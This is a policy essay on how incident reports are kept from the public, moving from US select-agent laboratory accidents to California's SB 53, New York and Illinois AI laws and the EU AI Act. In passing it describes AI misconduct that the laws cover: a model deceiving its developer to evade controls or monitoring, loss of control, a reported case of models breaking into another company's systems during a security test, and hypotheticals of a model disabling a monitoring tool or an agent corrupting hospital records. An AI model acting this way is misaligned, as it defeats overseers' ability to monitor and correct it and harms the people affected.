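Dugway had been sending out live spores for about a decade. Around half the supposedly killed batches in its stock contained some live spores. Investigators found that the original shipments, and samples that recipients had passed on, had reached nearly 200 laboratories, in every state and several foreign countries. Dozens of people took antibiotics as a precaution, and again nobody fell ill. The army stopped the shipments, and its investigators later criticised a complacent culture at Dugway and recommended that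 about a dozen people be held to account.

Dugway didn't report these releases because it didn't know about them. Its staff tested samples after irradiation, but the tests weren't sensitive enough to detect the few spores that survived. A promise of secrecy would not have led to more reports. Knowing about other laboratories' mistakes might have helped, but secrecy could have kept Dugway from learning about them.

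Ten months before a similar failure at Dugway was discovered, CDC had described its own failure to kill anthrax in a widely reported account, yet Dugway kept shipping samples. CDC had used a chemical and Dugway used radiation, but both needed to test thoroughly before shipping. Publishing an accident report evidently doesn't ensure that the people who most need it will act on it.

In 2016 GAO looked into how often laboratories had shipped or handled pathogens that they wrongly believed were dead. The programme had identified 10 such incidents from 2003 to 2015, and GAO found 11 more. The programme's reporting form had no clear way to flag these failures, so even officials who could read every report had trouble finding them, which limited what they could learn from the reports, however candid.

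A watchdog group, a CDC employee, scientists in Georgia and a private company first found the failures at Texas A&M, CDC and Dugway, not federal inspectors. Inspectors found the Q fever cases at Texas A&M only after an outsider had given them a reason to look. They were stretched in the early years. According to GAO, the number of organisations registered with CDC rose from 150 to 242 between 2004 and 2008, while the number of inspectors rose from 25 to 28.

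### What outsiders could find out

The Dugway story broke while USA Today was finishing a long investigation of high-containment laboratories. Its reporters, Alison Young and Nick Penzenstadler, had asked laboratories around the country for accident logs and safety committee minutes. They obtained thousands of pages describing hundreds of accidents and near misses.

The reporters also asked federal regulators which laboratories had faced enforcement action over select agents. CDC said that since 2003 it had referred 79 laboratories to the inspector general, who had fined 19 of them a total of about $2.4 million. It refused to name the laboratories, citing the 2002 act. The reporters could therefore learn that a technician at a state university had been bitten, but not which laboratories the government considered the worst offenders.

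In 2016, after an appeal by USA Today, CDC disclosed that one of its own laboratories was among the few whose permits the select agent programme had suspended. CDC took nearly two years to answer the newspaper's request for accident reports from its own laboratories, and it heavily redacted the pages it released.

CDC decided what the public could know about select agent laboratories while running several of them itself. Its officials may have applied the secrecy clause in good faith, but the clause also covered CDC's own embarrassments, which was bound to raise suspicion.

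Reporters have occasionally seen what the totals leave out. The agencies told Congress that the FBI had traced a package lost in transit between 2003 and 2006 to Belgium, where the contents were incinerated. Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation's High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007), a press account of individual incident reports, adds that the package contained plague bacteria and should have gone to the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology in 2003. By 2007 the bacteria no longer existed, so it is hard to see how those details could have helped a thief, and Congress would have learned much more from them about how serious the loss was.

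Some officials thought the secrecy went too far. In late 2014, a federal panel of security experts recommended a voluntary, anonymous and nonpunitive system for reporting laboratory accidents, and the White House endorsed its proposals in October 2015. The White House also wanted the public to get more information about the programme, and the first public annual report came out the following year. The programme's annual report for 2024 mentions the inspectors general's hotlines but not the anonymous system.

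Some laboratories voluntarily went further. The army's infectious disease institute in Maryland posted its accident figures for 2010 and 2011. Workers entered its maximum-containment laboratories 11,011 times in 2010 and had six incidents. The next year the incident rate rose almost fivefold, and the institute explained that it had started recording pinholes in the outer layer of gloves. Without that explanation, readers would have thought the laboratories had become much more dangerous.

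The programme's defenders can point to its report that, since 2003, no laboratory worker has died and no member of the public has fallen ill because of work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. That is a real achievement, and nothing in the three cases contradicts it. But the record doesn't show how many near misses went unreported.

### Accidents the public can ask about

Many of the same universities also report accidents to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose guidelines cover work with genetically modified organisms at institutions it funds. Laboratories must report significant accidents within 30 days, and the more serious exposures immediately. These reports have no equivalent of the select agent clause, so anyone can request them under FOIA, subject to the ordinary exemptions. Until 2025 the institutions also had to give the minutes of their biosafety committees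 to anyone who asked.

The reports to NIH that journalists have obtained don't especially lack detail, as they should if the prospect of publicity makes laboratories hold back. In 2020 ProPublica described 28 accidents that the University of North Carolina had reported to NIH over about five years, six of which involved engineered coronaviruses. In 2022 The Intercept described more than 5,500 pages of reports and correspondence from many institutions, which Edward Hammond and the arms control researcher Lynn Klotz had requested. One report concerned a graduate student in St Louis who pricked a finger while working with chikungunya virus and told nobody until the symptoms started.

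The student hid the accident from a supervisor, but the university was frank, reporting both the accident and the concealment to an agency whose files are open to the public. Other institutions were less prompt. The University of Wisconsin took about two months to tell NIH about a December 2019 accident with a bird flu virus that scientists had modified to spread between mammals. Its biosafety staff had judged that the trainee involved was not at risk.

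These examples are biased, because journalists can read only the reports that laboratories filed. NIH also differs from the select agent programme in other ways. It can withdraw funding but doesn't fine laboratories, and most of the organisms reported to it are less dangerous. A laboratory might be franker with NIH because it has less to fear, even if the prospect of publicity deters it a little. Until recently, reports also rarely became public, since few people requested them and the answers could take years.

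NIH then told institutions to post the minutes of all committee meetings held from 1 June 2025 on a public website. Previously, people had to request them. In May 2025 President Trump also ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious, until a new policy was ready. The order requires a public source of information about such projects, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

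Posting minutes may be a useful experiment. If committees start writing vaguer minutes, or if accident reports to NIH fall after mid-2025 while research volume stays level, supporters of confidentiality will have better evidence than they have from the select agent record. The funding penalties will make the result harder to interpret, because an institution may report less for fear of losing its grants rather than for fear of how its neighbours will react.

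Nobody can make a similar before-and-after comparison for select agents. Congress passed the reporting duty and the secrecy clause in the same act, and the earlier record is not a useful baseline because reporting was poor then too. In December 2001, a colleague told the army scientist Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI later accused of posting the anthrax letters, that she might have been exposed to spores. He tested the area and decontaminated her desk himself, without recording the incident or telling his superiors.

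Comparing laboratories would be more promising. In states with strong records laws, a public university has to assume that someone may request its copy of a release report, while a private university usually doesn't. If publicity discourages reporting, the public universities should report fewer releases per worker. CDC has the names, the reports and the number of approved workers for every laboratory it registers, so its staff could run the comparison. Outsiders can't, because the clause bars the agencies from giving them the reports or the names.

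## What does California's SB 53 keep from the public?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Like Congress in 2002, California's legislature created the reporting duty and the secrecy of the reports at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison is not possible here either.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives the public no right to read what a company tells the state when something goes wrong. It does require a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model.

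### What counts as a critical safety incident

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

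A frontier developer must report four kinds of incident involving its own frontier models:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies the model weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

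Under SB 53, deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report before any harm occurs. Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights on 1 March and the developer notices the same day. SB 53 does not require a report at that point. In September someone uses the stolen model in an attack that injures a bystander, and the developer learns of the connection on 10 September. It must then report by 25 September, almost seven months after the theft. It would not have to report at all if it never learned of the connection.

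Cal OES will collect hardly any near misses, unlike the select agent programme, so the secrecy will probably cover few reports. The secrecy also matters less for the worst events, because if a model helped to kill 50 people, the public would still hear about the deaths, though perhaps not about the model's part in them.

People outside the company, however, are unlikely to learn of deception without a report, and the company first judges whether the deception raised the risk enough to count. Incidents that injure nobody are the hard cases. In the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a security test.

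### What a report contains and when it is due

Cal OES must provide a way to report an incident that covers four items: the date, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. By comparison, a laboratory that loses a vial of a select agent must report the building and room. California's list leaves out the cause, the number of people harmed and what the company has done since, but the act sets a minimum, so Cal OES could ask for these on its form.

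A developer ordinarily has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, says the developer must still report to Cal OES within 15 days. The act is less clear, because it makes the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour one. A company's lawyers could argue that the 24-hour warning replaces the report, and then Cal OES might never receive reports of the most dangerous incidents.

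A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. Fifteen days is a short time to work out why a model misbehaved, so many first reports are likely to be incomplete. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that filed an honest report therefore has no clear duty to correct it if it later turns out to be wrong.

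Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's. The act also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

### What the exemption covers

Under section 22757.13(f), the California Public Records Act does not apply to incident reports submitted to Cal OES, large developers' summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, or employees' reports of dangers or violations. Developers send the internal-use summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The exemption also covers incident reports from members of the public, who can still publish their own copies.

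As with theft, loss and release reports, the exemption covers the whole document, not just its sensitive parts. Officials don't have to find that disclosure would cause harm, and the exemption has no end date.

SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid releasing incident reports, so Cal OES could choose to publish one. A developer trying to prevent this could argue that the act lists the officials who may receive reports, from which a court might infer that nobody else may. The developer could also point to the web page for Cal OES's reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where Cal OES tells developers and the public that they can "confidentially submit" reports.

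Neither argument seems strong, because the legislature wrote a stricter rule for reports on internal use. Cal OES must take all necessary precautions to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. That comes close to prohibiting disclosure. The act has no such rule for incident reports, which suggests that the legislature meant to leave officials some discretion over them.

The exemption covers reports submitted to Cal OES, so it doesn't cover a 24-hour warning to a police department. To withhold that warning, the police would have to rely on the ordinary exemption for investigation files, which would probably apply. If the developer warned the FBI instead, the federal FOIA would apply. The exemption also doesn't mention Cal OES's own notes, its assessment of an incident or its emails with the developer. Other exemptions might protect those records, but a requester could argue for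 their release.

The company's copy is not a government record. It can publish its own report at any time, as a laboratory can.

### If a federal standard takes over

Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require any report to California. A developer that tells Cal OES it will use the federal standard complies with SB 53 by meeting that standard, and violates SB 53 if it doesn't.

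If a developer reported only to a federal agency, Cal OES would hold no report and the California exemption would not apply. The public would have to request the report under FOIA, and its release would depend on FOIA's exemptions or any secrecy clause Congress added. Those incidents could also be missing from California's annual count, which covers only incidents Cal OES has reviewed.

A substitute may be some way off. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

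### Who can still read a report

The attorney general or Cal OES may send incident reports and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. The act doesn't require them to weigh the benefits of sharing or to share any individual report. Congress must be notified within 72 hours when a pathogen is lost at a federal laboratory, but California's legislators have no equivalent right to be told about an AI incident.

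When a report is shared with a federal agency or the legislature, a different records law may apply to the copy. A federal agency would need a FOIA exemption to withhold it, such as the one for confidential business information. The legislature has its own records law, the Legislative Open Records Act, which subdivision (f) doesn't mention.

The act does not list other AI developers among the recipients of incident reports. If a company reported that its model had learned to disable a widely used monitoring tool, Cal OES could tell the governor, but the act gives it no channel for telling the other companies that use the tool. Giving them the report would probably waive its exemption from public disclosure for everyone. Cal OES could perhaps pass on the lesson without sharing the report itself.

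### The annual report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must produce a similar report about employees' disclosures.

The committee's September analysis calls these reports public summaries, but the act only requires officials to send them to the legislature and the governor. The public will probably be able to read them anyway, since subdivision (f) doesn't cover them. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's online register of required reports, lists the legislature as the recipient and has a column for a link to each edition.

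Cal OES will find it harder to anonymise its report than the select agent programme does, because only a handful of companies train models at this scale, while the programme covers 230 organisations. If the report mentioned one loss-of-control incident that injured three people, readers could probably identify the company from news coverage. Cal OES may therefore write the report too vaguely for readers to learn much from it.

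A report of no incidents would be as hard to interpret as a low count from laboratories, and it could also mean that incidents occurred but injured nobody. Employees' disclosures could help a little, because several warnings from employees in a year with no reported incidents would look suspicious. But the incident report and the report on employees' disclosures both omit names, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the warnings came from a company that had failed to report an incident.

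### Secrecy without immunity

SB 53 keeps a developer's incident reports from the public, but nothing in the act stops the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it.

A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident or for failing to follow its own published framework. An honest account of how a model got past its safeguards may be the best evidence that the company broke its framework. Reporting can therefore expose the company to a framework penalty, but staying silent risks a penalty for not reporting, plus penalties for any violations the attorney general later discovers.

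Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, at $500 million a year. Texas A&M paid the same amount in 2008, and the university's best-known critic doubted that it would deter anyone.

SB 53 doesn't limit anyone's rights or remedies under other laws. A person injured by a model can still sue, and an exemption from public-records requests doesn't make a document privileged in court. Secrecy therefore gives little protection to a company that fears lawsuits, and the company may decide to put as little as possible in its short and plain statement of the incident.

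### How the secrecy clause developed

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote its predecessor, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and make redacted records available to the public and the attorney general. Developers would have withheld sensitive passages from these records instead of whole documents, and the attorney general could have demanded the full versions. Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security and that regulation should rest on evidence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the controversy helped push later state bills towards transparency and away from liability.

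Newsom then asked for advice from a working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In June 2025, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended that developers report incidents and suggested that government could keep the reports confidential to protect proprietary information. It also noted that some reporting systems allow confidential or anonymous reports to encourage people to file them.

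The working group didn't expect confidentiality to be enough. It warned that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with reactions to vaccines, and suggested that safe harbours or other incentives could help. It also thought agencies might need authority to share anonymised findings with other companies. The legislature adopted confidentiality but neither of these suggestions.

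SB 53's reporting duty shrank over the summer. The version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis would have required more incidents to be reported and more information about internal risks to be published.

| | Drafts in summer 2025 | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Attorney general | Cal OES |
| Theft of model weights | Any unauthorised access | Only if death or bodily injury results |
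| Loss of control | Death, injury or financial damage | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception by a model | Any, outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Developer publishes them | Developer sends Cal OES confidential summaries |
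| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The lower casualty threshold was one of the few changes that widened the law. The change to internal-use assessments did the most to reduce what the public can read. In July the committee had said that publishing these assessments was particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model.

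According to the bill digests in *SB 53* (2025), a tracker by the news organisation CalMatters, the records exemption in an earlier version of the bill also covered summaries of auditors' reports. That part of the exemption became unnecessary when the legislature dropped the audits.

Amendments in July added the annual report and the power to share reports as a partial remedy for the secrecy. The committee worried that if only the attorney general saw the incident reports, other decision-makers could overlook serious risks. The same round of amendments added the 24-hour warning because the committee doubted that the attorney general was the right official to respond to an emergency.

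California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any law that limits access to public records. SB 53's one-sentence justification is that publishing the reports might endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident". It doesn't mention trade secrets or claim that secrecy will encourage companies to report. The exemption therefore rests on security, as the select agent clause does.

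The exemption is broader than its justification. A report that may contain dangerous details could be released with those details redacted, as the act allows for the frameworks and model reports that companies publish. The risk of compromising a response also fades once the response is over, but the exemption does not expire.

### Arguments over the clause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill. In its letter to the legislature, the company listed confidential summaries of internal risks among the bill's useful requirements. It argued that without a legal standard, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic already published much of what the bill required, so it had an interest in rivals having to do the same.

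The main industry objection was that the state might not keep the information secure. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, warned that criminals and foreign adversaries would try to steal the internal-use summaries from Cal OES. The concern is serious because a single archive describing the dangerous abilities of every leading company's unreleased models would be an obvious target. The bill already contained the need-to-know rule when the groups wrote, but they evidently thought it insufficient.

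They were less convincing when they cited the working group in support. In the passage they quoted, the working group accepted that companies can safely publish general details about risks but recommended care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities to the public. Elsewhere it concluded that companies could give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk if the government had good security.

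The same groups wanted more time to investigate before reporting and at least 60 days to correct violations without penalty. The legislature didn't grant this limited protection from punishment.

Other critics think officials will learn too little even with full access to the reports. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. SB 53, for example, requires a company that redacts a published framework to keep the original for five years, but it has no matching rule for incident logs. Cal OES must review reports, but the act gives it no power to inspect a developer or demand documents. If the evidence is gone by the time anyone asks for it, releasing the report years later won't reveal much.

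In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie guide to carrying out the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) regard SB 53 as a critical first step but conclude that California still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Cuéllar, a co-author who helped lead the working group, now works at Anthropic, and another co-author has joined Cal OES.

SB 53 relies on frontier developers and the public to voluntarily report incidents involving smaller, freely available models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that these incidents, too, need independent reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

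Employees could in principle disclose what company reports leave out, but the legislature narrowed the law here too. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments limited who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The special protections now cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors, including outside testers and auditors, lost them.

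SB 53's whistleblower section protects covered employees who go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not those who go to a newspaper. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report violations. The SB 53 exemption keeps reports made under its own protections out of public view. This makes sense for protecting the employee's identity, but it also hides the official warnings most likely to contradict a company's account, which is also kept from the public.

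### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the free-market American Enterprise Institute, compares them with California's law and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. That argument fits the published frameworks better than the incident reports, which in California only officials can see.

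New York's deadline is much shorter. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) states that large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that discovered an incident on a Monday would have to tell New York by Thursday but could wait almost two more weeks before telling California. The earlier report would help officials respond, though it would probably contain fewer facts.

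New York, like California, has reduced its penalties. The version of the bill its legislature first passed allowed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat offences. The Paypers reports that the maximum for a first violation is now $1 million.

The three states send reports to different kinds of agency. According to KPMG, an accounting and advisory firm, New York's reports go to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Illinois's go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which consults the state's attorney general. KPMG's summary defines a critical safety incident much as California does, including the condition that stolen weights must lead to death or injury. New York's faster reporting will therefore make little difference to a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

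Each state's records law governs the copy of a report that the state holds, so California's exemption does not apply in New York or Illinois. If a company reports the same incident in all three states, a journalist whose request California denies could still ask New York for its copy. The company can rely on secrecy only if all three states withhold the report.

Officials in the three states may also want to compare reports, but SB 53 doesn't list other states among the permitted recipients. New York may have an easier route. Narayan argues that an existing platform for financial regulators could let states securely share confidential safety reports (*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, 2026). If California joined, its officials would first have to decide whether SB 53 allowed them to contribute.

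Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers, a check that California dropped. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as the first state law to require such audits annually, starting in 2028. An auditor who finds an unreported incident in a company's files would give officials evidence that doesn't depend on the company's candour. If the audits cover the same companies that report to Cal OES, they could also be the first outside test of whether California's confidential reports are complete.

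## What does the EU AI Act keep from the public?

A company that sells a frontier model in both California and Europe has to report its failures to the EU as well as to California. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required such reports by July 2025, two months before Newsom signed California's SB 53.

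Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report "without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Models with systemic risk are roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models in ability. The act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the act's preamble, applies the duty to incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use.

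Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft guidance (European Commission, 2025) does not cover Article 55. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, though the EU has since postponed other duties on high-risk systems until December 2027.

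One event can trigger both duties. If a German firm built a recruitment tool on an American company's model, and the tool rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, the German firm would report to a German authority under Article 73. The American company would report to the AI Office under Article 55 if it learned that its model was involved.

### What counts as serious

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

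- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's list of serious incidents is broader in some ways than the one in California's SB 53. It includes injury to a single person and unlawful discrimination that injures nobody. But it omits deception by a model, which SB 53 can cover even when nobody is hurt, and it also omits near misses.

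DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which refers to an AI "system", meaning a finished product such as a chatbot. Article 55 regulates the models on which such products are built. A provider whose model caused trouble before anyone had built a product on it could therefore argue that no AI system had malfunctioned.

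Lawyers already disagree about how far the definition reaches. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### Deadlines and contents

The act doesn't define "undue delay", but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, sets deadlines in days. Signing the code is voluntary, and Article 55 lets signatories rely on it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta declined, so it has the same legal duty but no fixed deadlines.

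The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets the deadline for the first report by type of harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

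The Code gives companies less time to report a cybersecurity breach than a death, presumably because the intruder may still have access. Each deadline runs from the day the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. The Code also allows delay in "exceptional circumstances" without defining them.

The first report must give:

- the dates of the incident
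- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model
- the material that shows the model's involvement
- what the company has done or will do
- what it recommends the authorities do

The company must note in the report anything it doesn't yet know. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company must send a final report that adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses.

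If a company discovered on 1 March that its model had carried out a serious cyberattack, it would have to report the attack by 6 March and send updates by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolved the incident on 1 May, the final report would be due by 30 June. Under SB 53, the company could send a short statement without updating it later.

The AI Office should therefore learn much more from each report than Cal OES does. Companies must also keep their records for at least five years. They may redact reports only as far as other EU law requires.

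### Stolen weights

Under the Code, an unauthorised actor or the model itself exfiltrates model weights by accessing them in secure storage or transferring them out of it. An intruder's access to the files would therefore count even if the intruder copied nothing. The company would have five days to report it and, unlike in California, would have to report it even if nobody had been hurt.

The Code's rule may go further than the act. Article 3(49) doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code's glossary, the act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A company could argue that a quiet theft has not yet led to any of the four harms and so isn't a serious incident.

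The AI Office could reply that the theft is serious harm to property. Weights can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property as a form of property. That seems the better argument. A company that had signed the Code would also look bad arguing against a deadline it had accepted. A company that hadn't signed would have more room to stay silent.

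### The template and the promise about blame

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. Its fields follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission hoped the form would promote "consistent and transparent reporting", according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), though "transparent" here means transparent to officials. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, says one would expect a field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

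The Commission also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code includes the same sentence, but neither American law has an equivalent. The statement could make a hesitant company more willing to report, because lawyers often advise against writing anything that resembles a confession.

Reporting an incident doesn't protect a company from punishment. The AI Office can read the report, open an investigation because of it and use its facts to support a fine. act legal compares the treatment of these reports to EU data-protection law, under which reporting a data breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold for them in practice. Germany's data-protection statute gives firmer protection, barring authorities from using a company's breach notification against it in proceedings for a fine unless the company consents.

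### What Article 78 protects

Article 55(3) requires the Commission to treat anything it obtains under Article 55, including trade secrets, according to the confidentiality rules in Article 78. The Code repeats this requirement for everything signatories send. Article 78 also covers the rest of the act, so some of its provisions have little to do with models.

Its first paragraph, which activemind.legal's *Article 78* reproduces, binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the act, including outside experts. They must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain so as to protect five interests in particular:

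- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- effective enforcement of the act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

The trade-secrets item has an exception that refers to the EU's trade secrets directive, which doesn't penalise people who reveal a secret in the course of journalism or to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

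Article 78 protects specific interests, while SB 53 and the select agent clause protect whole documents. Article 78 therefore gives weak grounds for withholding a paragraph that contains no trade secret and whose release would endanger nobody and hamper no investigation, even if the paragraph is part of an incident report. The AI Office could probably publish a redacted report on its own initiative.

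The second paragraph requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, to secure it against intruders and to delete it once they no longer need it. This would have pleased the industry groups that feared hackers would break into Cal OES, but it also means the public can't request documents that officials have deleted.

The third paragraph covers information that authorities exchange in confidence about high-risk systems used by the police, border guards or immigration and asylum services. If disclosing it would endanger security, officials must first consult the authority it came from and the body using the system. This rule will rarely matter for a report about a model.

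The fourth paragraph preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so confidentiality is a poor excuse for not warning the public of a danger.

Companies have an incentive to label too much information as secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade-secrecy claims as an enforcement challenge for the act. The AI Office has to check each claim, even though the company knows far more about its own technology than the office does.

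The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's preamble, gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities as the reason for the rule. This means trust between officials, who may hesitate to share a file if their counterparts might leak it. Like the American lawmakers, the EU didn't claim that secrecy would make companies more candid.

### The officials' own duty

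Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty forbids officials from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies, even after they leave their jobs. The EU's staff rules also forbid officials from disclosing, without authorisation, anything they learn at work, unless it is already public. Officials who break these rules can be dismissed.

The EU's General Court held in *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006) that professional secrecy covers information a company sends only if a limited number of people know it, its disclosure could seriously harm the company or someone else, and the interest at risk deserves protection. In *Baumeister* (2018), a case about a financial regulator's files, the Court of Justice added that business information at least five years old has usually lost its sensitivity, unless the company shows otherwise.

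The duty protects informants too. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission evidence that the company was breaking competition law. The Commission later passed on copies of documents that helped the company identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half the damage he suffered.

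The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to open a channel for whistleblowers at AI companies that allowed anonymous communication. The Commission launched one in November 2025. Unlike SB 53, EU whistleblower law can also protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

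### Deciding a journalist's request

Suppose an AI agent corrupts a Dublin hospital's records, patients are seriously harmed, and the model's developer reports the incident. A journalist then asks the Commission for the report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law.

1. The journalist doesn't have to give a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer, and another 15 in exceptional cases, such as a request for a very long document.
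2. The AI Office asks the company whether it objects, unless the answer is already obvious. The company can argue for secrecy but has no veto.
3. Officials consider whether they can presume harm and refuse the whole document without examining it.
4. If they can't, they look for absolute exceptions. Patients' details would come out to protect privacy. A description of how to make the agent attack another hospital would come out to protect public security. Courts give officials wide discretion over security.
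5. They then consider whether the rest would harm the company's commercial interests or an investigation. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical.
6. If it would, they ask whether an overriding public interest justifies release anyway.
7. They release whatever no exception covers.

If the Commission refuses, the journalist has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider, and the same time limits apply to the second answer. The Commission could take 60 working days, or about 12 weeks, over the two rounds. After that the journalist can complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the General Court.

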